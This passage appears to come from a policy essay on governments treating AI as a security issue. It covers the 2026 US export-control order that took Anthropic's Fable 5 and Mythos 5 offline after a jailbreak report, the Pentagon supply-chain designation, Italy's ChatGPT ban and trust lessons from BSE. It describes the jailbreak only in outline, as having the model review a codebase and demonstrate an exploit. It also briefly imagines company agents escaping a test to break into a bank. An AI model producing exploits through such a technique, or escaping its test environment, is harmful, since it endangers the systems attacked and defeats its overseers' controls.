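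By that standard, the larger risks that people fear from AI would justify very strict rules. Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, spread evenly over the decade, is about 1 per cent a year. That is more than 10,000 expected deaths a year per million people, over 100 times Starr's limit. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such risks as speculative, but anyone who believes Hubinger's figure has a poor case for relaxing safety standards to develop powerful AI sooner.

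### Do governments mean the same thing by "safety"?

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI documents from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025, to find out what each government associates with the word "safety". In Chinese they used *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

They had a computer move a window of 15 words through the texts and record which terms appeared in it together. For two terms *x* and *y*, let *P* be the share of windows that contain a term or a pair. The strength of the link is then:

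log₂[*P*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))] ÷ [−log₂ *P*(*x*, *y*)]

A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together. If two terms each appear in 10 per cent of windows, they would appear together in 1 per cent by chance. If they actually appear together in 5 per cent, the score is 0.54.

| Documents | Terms most closely linked to "safety" | Windows containing the closest term |
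|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.52), security (0.32) | 975 |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | 15 |
| China | stability (0.24), testing (0.23) | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the name "AI safety". They write that the EU certifies products to keep them from harming people's health or rights, the United States tries to make systems perform reliably, and China protects social order. If they are right, a shared declaration on "AI safety" may commit its signatories to very little.

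The European result is based on plenty of text, but the American one is based on almost none. A word that appears once falls into 15 successive windows, so "robustness" and "reliability" probably each appear only once in the American documents. The formula gives high scores to rare words that happen to appear near the word of interest. "Harm", which is far more common in the American texts, scores only 0.18. "Finance" appears six times, yet Guo and Zhang treat it as one of the main channels of American regulation.

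Guo and Zhang do not say how many documents they used. One was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, so the American texts partly describe an abandoned policy. They acknowledge that official texts may differ from what regulators do, and that their data cover only three years. They also assume that all three governments have securitised AI, but much of what they found, such as product certificates and registration forms, looks more like ordinary regulation.

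### Official practice since 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name made the work sound closer to policing and defence, but the institute continued to support research on keeping AI under human control, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for such research with foreign partners.

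In June 2025, the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A year later, his department restricted Anthropic's models on national security grounds.

On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI as a conspiracy. An intelligence chief is likely to see more secret evidence about foreign hackers than a science adviser, but is less likely to publish it. The appointment moved AI closer to the security services even though the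 president was denying the threat that might have justified it, which is hard to explain with a theory that starts from what leaders say.

The US also agreed to discuss AI with China. Axios reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

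The incident channel could be useful even if the governments mean different things by "safety". If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack. American officials could call to explain what had happened, provided that the company had noticed and the Chinese government believed them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they still agreed on very little. Neither side has to give up its own view of the race to use such a channel, so the channel won't slow the race.

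### When the threat is real

Some threats justify exceptional measures. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd summarises her theory of when securitisation is morally permissible, which she modelled on the just war tradition. There must be a real threat to survival, and whatever it endangers must be worth protecting. The people who act must sincerely intend to protect it. They must expect to do more good than harm, and to have a better chance of success than a less harmful policy would. Their measures must fit the threat, cause as little harm as possible, respect certain human rights and end as soon as the threat has passed. Floyd thinks exceptional action becomes a duty if ordinary politics has already failed to deal with a real threat.

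Parts of the AI problem fit these conditions fairly well. AI agents can attack thousands of systems before a committee can arrange a hearing. Foreign spies may try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a company can't run its own counterintelligence service. Officials may also know about a planned attack from a source they can't reveal. In such cases a government needs people with security clearances and the power to act within hours.

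The conditions also rule out many policies. If a company can fix a dangerous jailbreak in two days, and nobody is likely to exploit it before then, cutting off all its customers fails because a less harmful policy is available, even though the flaw is real. Export limits meant to protect an American company's market share would fail the test of intention. An unfair hiring algorithm can do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten anyone's survival, so ordinary law should deal with it.

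Replying to Floyd, the criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials would apply her tests. They often deny that they are doing anything exceptional, and during an alarm they say there is no time for such questions. He also compares securitisation with moral panic, since researchers on both tend to assume that a reaction is excessive without showing it. Floyd does better by requiring a real threat. But it is still hard to show whether a reaction to the risk of extinction by AI is excessive, because she asks for a "sufficiently high probability" and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Her conditions are easier to apply to a stolen model or a planned cyberattack.

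### State control of frontier development

The strongest security policy would be for the state to take over frontier model development. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a US government project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI first. The government could nationalise development without owning everything, by merging the leading laboratories, directing them through defence contracts, or leaving them private and deciding which models they may train and release.

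State control would solve some problems. A single national project would have no domestic rival, so it could stop for six months to repair a fault. It could also share secret intelligence with its engineers and would not need to please investors. People who fear extinction might support the project because it could pause, and people who fear China might support it because it could use secret intelligence, though the two groups would want it to move at very different speeds.

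One of the main objections to nationalising AI to end the race between companies is that it could worsen the race between countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China, which might respond by speeding up its own work or sabotaging the project. The United States hid the original project in remote towns, but satellites can see a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

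A state monopoly would also concentrate power, which *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers the most important reason against the idea. Competing companies can expose one another's failures and offer customers an alternative, and a merger would remove both checks. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) notes that regulators and public opinion can hold commercial developers to account, whereas people who build AI for the state answer to their superiors in secret. Coxon was able to resign, post his warning and appear on television in the same week, but a researcher on a classified project might go to prison for issuing such a warning.

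The practical obstacles are also considerable. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, a little over $30 billion in today's money, and each of the largest American technology companies now invests more than that in a year. Many of the best researchers are foreign citizens, who would struggle to get security clearances. A president could not simply seize the laboratories. When Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so.

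Fear of theft is the best security argument for nationalising AI companies, but preventing theft doesn't require public ownership. Governments already make private defence contractors guard secret designs, vet their staff and admit inspectors. Congress could impose similar duties on the few companies that train frontier models and still leave their researchers free to resign and speak about dangers that are not secret.

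## Emergency orders against AI models and developers

A government can control which models an AI company releases without owning the company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within five hours two of the world's most capable models were offline for everyone. Three months earlier the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Both times, officials relied on existing laws that Congress had not written with chatbots in mind.

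### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

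Officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off the telecommunications company's access when the government asked. According to The Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

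Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, but the next day's order covered only Anthropic's.

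The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours in talks early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. An official also told Fox Business that the company had said Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

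Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

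Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, could use it too. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

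### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the government's case in a post on X that weekend, writing that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he also claimed that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first insisted that the problem wasn't real. A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue.

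Officials had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and the report that the safeguards had failed came from an Anthropic investor, which stood to lose money if the company was harmed. Anthropic gave most of its technical defence after the order.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave only verbal evidence. It describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, which is also what a defender would do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the earlier statement did not mention.

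Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and it reports that all of them produced the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, but Anthropic ran these tests itself.

A jailbreak that produces a harmless result may still be dangerous, because the same method may work for worse requests. Anthropic responds that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within that margin. The company still trained a new filter, which it says stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

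### Is using a model through a server an export?

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Most export rules apply to everyone who sells a listed item or deals with certain buyers. With such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, tells a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

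Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence services in a small group of countries, including Russia and China. Yet his order covered foreigners of every nationality. He also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told reporters that the department had never used that power.

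Under American law, an export can happen inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a French engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. It was written for blueprints and source code, which the recipient can keep.

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to a data centre, where the model works out an answer, and receives only that answer. Commerce could argue that the export was the model's weights, the answer or the access itself.

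The weights fit the law best, since anyone who has them can run their own copy of the model. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

A model's answer could count as an export if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack. That would support a ban on such answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. An essay plan for a foreign student, for example, would not count as an export on this basis.

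Access is the weakest of the three. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those rules to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would have little purpose if existing law clearly covered such use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

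Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. In response, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. The deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison helps but doesn't settle the question, because distillation may need less skill than reconstructing source code and can copy abilities that nobody knows how to write down.

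Anthropic had another possible defence, an exemption for software already widely available to the public. It would have been awkward to argue both that Fable 5 was widely available and that no user had ever received it, although lawyers often plead inconsistent alternatives.

Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, before any court had ruled on the order. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the ordinary court review of federal agencies, so challengers must argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". There seems to be a good case for controlling the model's weights but a poor one for restricting ordinary customers, who were nearly all of the people affected.

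### Applying the proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada, Britain and the European Union use a proportionality test to decide whether a government has interfered too much with someone's rights. American courts have no such general test, so they would not have used one to decide a lawsuit over Fable 5. The test is still a good way to assess the order because its four steps separate questions that people easily confuse.

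| Step | What a court asks | Facts about the Fable 5 order that are not public |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is the purpose important enough to justify limiting rights? | Which threat officials meant to prevent |
| Suitability | Does the measure help to achieve it? | Amazon's full report and the government's own tests of Fable 5 and rival models |
| Necessity | Would a milder measure have worked as well? | Exactly what officials asked for on 12 June and what Anthropic answered |
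| Balance | Do the benefits outweigh the harm? | How likely officials thought an attack was, and what the shutdown cost |

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick for much of this in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require them to. His account could be true even if Jassy's call set the timing, since security officials had already been asking for controls, but he did not publish the evaluation.

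Preventing foreign cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, but officials gave outsiders reasons to suspect that the order was meant to punish Anthropic for its politics, which would not be legitimate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. His reaction shows only that one cabinet member was pleased. Lutnick signed the letter, and other officials had spent the spring repairing relations with Anthropic. A court would probably accept the stated aim.

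A measure is suitable if it contributes something to its aim, which is normally easy to show. The order did stop foreigners from using the jailbreak on Fable 5, but if Anthropic's tests are right, they could get the same results from other models, including a Chinese one beyond the reach of American export controls. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two reasons for controlling a model. A government could act only when a model adds to what an adversary can already do, or it could act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks the broader approach deserves more respect than its critics allow, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. This is true of leaked weights but less true of a model on a server, which the company can switch off as soon as someone misuses it, although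 the attacker would still know about any flaw they had found.

The jailbreak also can't explain why the order included Mythos 5, which already lacked many of the safeguards a jailbreak would bypass. Officials must have had a separate worry about Mythos, probably that one of its approved users would pass access to China. Lutnick's June letters support this reading, because his department assessed "diversion risks" before it restored some users' access.

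In a similar case in 2013, Britain's Supreme Court struck down a Treasury order that had cut an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat, off from the country's financial markets. The judges accepted that the government could act against Iran's nuclear programme. But they ruled five to four that singling out one bank was arbitrary and disproportionate when the problem was common to Iranian banks generally, and six to three that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order. Jassy's warning covered all frontier models, so by the same reasoning Lutnick would have had to show what made Anthropic's different.

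The order is hardest to justify on grounds of necessity. Officials could have asked Anthropic to block the specific technique, which it later did, or to turn off help with finding software flaws for a few days and leave everything else running. They could also have restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that only ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and said it was not introducing compulsory licensing.

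The government says it tried persuasion and Anthropic refused. The order is much easier to defend if Amodei rejected any fix at all, because that left officials with fewer options. But if the company had 90 minutes and no details, it never had a proper chance to offer a fix. Either way, a refusal on a Friday afternoon doesn't explain why the controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June.

A court would compare the harm the order prevented with the harm it caused. Suppose officials thought the jailbreak created a 2 per cent chance of a $100 billion attack over a year. If that risk was spread evenly, the chance of an attack during the 18 days was about 0.1 per cent, for an expected loss of roughly $100 million. Anthropic claims that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so the order would have cost more than it saved if the average user lost at least a dollar. But if Anthropic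 would not have fixed the flaw without the order, the order also reduced the danger for the rest of the year, and its benefit could be up to 20 times as large.

Users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which limited their losses. But CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans, who learned that Washington could cut off their tools without notice. National Law Review adds that companies could lose a service even if all their staff were American, because their software might use Fable 5 automatically.

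On the public evidence, the order fails the necessity part of the test. It also looks like a policy overreaction, judged by what officials could have found out in a day or two. The government's own testing centre already had experience with the model. Secret evidence that a hostile group was using the jailbreak, or was about to copy Mythos, could reverse this judgement. Whether the order was also a case of elite panic depends on what officials feared that afternoon, which nobody outside the government knows.

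### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to prohibit its use for controlling autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred its products from Pentagon contracts. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never before given this label to an American business.

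Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results on them. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that he had misused a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found that Hegseth had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out on AI policy. The court permanently blocked the designation he had made under that law.

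On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

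The 2018 law has its own necessity test, which lets officials exclude a supplier only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon could have let its contract with Anthropic end and bought from a competitor. It would reply that a contractor might build Claude into equipment that soldiers depend on, where a refusal during combat could get soldiers killed. That is a good reason to exclude Claude from weapons systems, but not from a contractor's payroll department. The majority accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would work, even though the government kept using its own version of Claude after the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping the steps that the law requires before an exclusion.

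In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation remained in force.

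### A request to OpenAI

The government treated OpenAI more gently. In June 2026, the company limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model because officials asked it to. Axios reported that OpenAI complained such government reviews were not sustainable.

A request does less damage than a shutdown and leaves a company free to argue, so on grounds of necessity officials should try it first. But a request has no published reasons, no time limit and no legal basis that a customer could challenge in court. A company that has seen its rival lose two models in an evening may also not feel free to refuse. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

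### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it doubted that the company had a legal basis for training on that data and found no check on users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority set conditions for the service's return, and OpenAI restored it on 28 April after meeting enough of them.

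The Italian ban lasted about ten days longer than the Fable 5 order, but it was easier to contest. The authority published its reasons at the start and told the company within two weeks what it had to change. Privacy breaches are also less urgent than cyberattacks, and officials could discuss them openly, whereas a public description of a working jailbreak might help attackers.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how losing access to the chatbot affected programmers' output. They compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries that kept ChatGPT, using records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. If output fell by 10 per cent in Italy and 2 per cent in the other countries in the same week, they would attribute the 8-point difference to the ban.

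Their first paper, in 2023, followed more than 8,000 professional users. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Interest in tools that disguise a user's location also rose, so many Italians probably found a way around the block. A later version, which covered more than 36,000 users and also measured code quality, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

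The change in results is a reason not to quote the 50 per cent figure as the harm done by an AI ban. People may lose two days setting up a workaround, and beginners may do better when they have to think for themselves. ChatGPT was also much less useful to programmers in 2023 than frontier models were in 2026. The same method would work badly for Fable 5, because Anthropic switched it off in every country at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Its users also could not get around the shutdown by disguising their location.

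### Do emergency powers shrink back?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows suddenly during a war or a depression and shrinks when the emergency ends, but stays permanently larger than it would have been otherwise. He called this the ratchet effect. Some new agencies survive because their staff and the people who benefit defend them. Courts approve measures during the emergency, and their rulings remain as precedents. The public also gets used to controls that would have shocked it before.

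An emergency power can remain law after the emergency ends and later be used for another purpose. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control business with Germany. In March 1933, when the country was at peace, President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the United States. Congress approved his action a few days later.

Critics of the theory reply that governments also grew in quiet times and in countries that had fewer emergencies. It is hard to know how large a government would have been without a war. The Patriot Act is a cleaner test because Congress wrote expiry dates into it.

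Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and gave investigators wider powers to tap telephones and obtain records. Some members worried about the haste, so 16 of the surveillance provisions were set to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set a new deadline for the other two, then extended them repeatedly. One allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other let the FBI demand business records.

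The National Security Agency secretly used the records provision to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and the next year a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the investigation. In 2015, with the provision about to expire, Congress banned the bulk collection and renewed the rest. Both remaining provisions lapsed in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on another extension, but investigators can still use them in cases that began earlier.

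Fourteen of the 16 temporary powers became permanent, and the other two lasted more than 18 years instead of four. This is close to what Higgs would predict. The expiry dates had some effect, since the 2015 deadline forced a vote that might otherwise never have happened. The ratchet effect describes how large the state is after a crisis, but a larger state isn't necessarily a mistake, since a government may keep a power because it is sensible. For example, one of the permanent provisions lets a single judge issue a warrant for emails held anywhere in the country, and few people would want to repeal it.

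The bureau gave up the Fable 5 order completely after 18 days, but it kept the power to send another letter, so the order's end is weaker evidence against Higgs than it first seems. No court has ruled that using a model through a server is not an export. A judge may now decline to rule on this in Legion Legaltech's case, because there is no longer an order to strike down.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, notify them of serious jailbreaks and supply computing power for government research. It had done some testing with the government for nearly two years and might have offered more even without the order. Still, developers could treat government review as optional before June, and Kessler's remark in July suggests that they should no longer do so. The supply-chain designation has lasted much longer than the order, and the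 September ruling would let the Pentagon exclude other American suppliers that restrict how it uses their products.

This looks like the beginning of a ratchet, although a few months is too short to be sure. Congress took more than four years to make most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers permanent. Those powers had expiry dates, so someone had to defend keeping them, whereas Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and could have stayed in force without a vote. The case for calling this a ratchet would be much stronger if the bureau sent similar letters to other developers or turned the June order into a general rule, and much weaker if a court or Congress limited the bureau's authority over remote access.

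## How trust in governments and AI companies is lost

Commerce officials never published the evidence behind their June order against Fable 5, so outsiders had to decide whether to believe the officials without it. People are often in this position with AI, because hardly anyone can test a frontier model or read a secret intelligence report. They have to rely on companies and governments whose claims they can't check, which is roughly what researchers mean by trust.

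### Why bad news counts for more

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues had shown 103 college students 45 imaginary news items about a large nuclear power plant in their community. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7. Items that lowered trust got the top rating far more often than items that raised it. The only item that raised trust strongly was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

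Slovic thought that bad events affect trust more than good ones partly because they are easier to notice. An accident happens on a particular day and makes the news, while safe operation is thousands of days when nothing happens. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible. And those who distrust an organisation often avoid it, so they miss experiences that might change their minds.

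It can be rational to lose trust after one accident and regain it slowly. Suppose a careful manager has an accident in 1 per cent of months and a careless one in 10 per cent. An accident is then ten times as likely under the careless manager. A month without an accident is only 1.1 times as likely under the careful manager (99 ÷ 90), because careless managers also avoid accidents in most months. It therefore takes just over 24 accident-free months to cancel out the evidence of one accident.

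The students were reacting to invented news, and the good and bad items weren't a fair match, because a cover-up is more extreme than a staff training course. Mathew White and Richard Eiser reported in 2005 that the asymmetry was stronger for specific events than for general policies. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which drew on two surveys covering nuclear power and the food supply, found that people's reactions depended on how much they already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

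### Mad cow disease in Britain

In 1986, British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. It had spread through feed containing the remains of other cattle. In 1989, the government's scientific advisers judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. That November, ministers banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

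In May 1990 scientists found a similar disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE could cross between species. Some schools stopped serving beef. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat beef safely. Ministers repeated this for years. In February 1994 the Welsh secretary, John Redwood, told Parliament that beef was safe for anyone, "including patients in hospital".

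On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that his advisers had found a new pattern of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in ten people under 42. He said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban, but stressed that there was still no scientific proof. He also stressed that the remaining risk was probably extremely small. He had no specific advice on children yet, but promised some after the advisers met that weekend. Harriet Harman, for the opposition, called for "no more photo-calls of Ministers feeding beefburgers to their children".

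Another member asked whether scientists had ruled out a link in their earlier advice. Dorrell replied that they had only ever said there was no evidence of one, and that the government had introduced controls in case a link existed. He described the advice fairly, but ministers had made a much stronger claim to the public, "safe for everyone".

The British government's campaign to reassure the public about BSE, or mad cow disease, was a well-meant case of elite panic. About 180 people in Britain have died of variant CJD, the human form of the disease. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), the government did not lie, because it believed the risk to people was remote. But it was preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction", and its campaign was a mistake. The public felt betrayed when the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to people,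 and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

The reassurance probably weakened the precautions too. The BSE Inquiry calls the government's measures sensible, but says officials didn't tell the people carrying them out that BSE might endanger humans. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks beef is perfectly safe has little reason to remove all of the spinal cord.

### From beef to genetically modified food

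Genetically modified (GM) soya from the United States began to reach Europe in autumn 1996, a few months after Dorrell's announcement. In 1999 several European governments said they would block new approvals of GM crops, and the EU approved none until 2004.

The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that consumers often connected BSE with genetic modification, although the two were unrelated. The connection makes more sense as a judgement about regulators, because people who had heard officials say that beef was safe had reason to doubt what the same officials said about genetically modified soya.

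The timing only partly supports this explanation. From February 1996, two British supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well for about two years after the BSE announcement. Sales fell sharply only after August 1998, when a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats.

European attitudes to regulation had also begun to change before most people had heard of BSE. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, dates the change to the mid-1980s. Until then American rules on health and environmental risks had generally been stricter, and afterwards European rules often were. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the BSE crisis reached the Continent in late 2000, more than a year after governments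 there had turned against GM crops. BSE therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may still have influenced Continental shoppers, who had heard the British news in 1996.

According to the workshop paper, by late 1999 about 60 per cent of the food in American grocery shops came from GM seeds, but only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold any. Their acceptance of GM food therefore does not prove that they trusted their regulators more.

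BSE probably deepened an existing suspicion of regulators and gave campaigners a powerful example. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were less safe than conventional ones. If they are right, Europeans who had good reason to distrust their governments over beef became too suspicious of GM foods that were fairly safe.

### Do false alarms wear people out?

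Officials who exaggerate a danger may also lose trust, at least if people remember the warnings that proved wrong. Researchers can test this with tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

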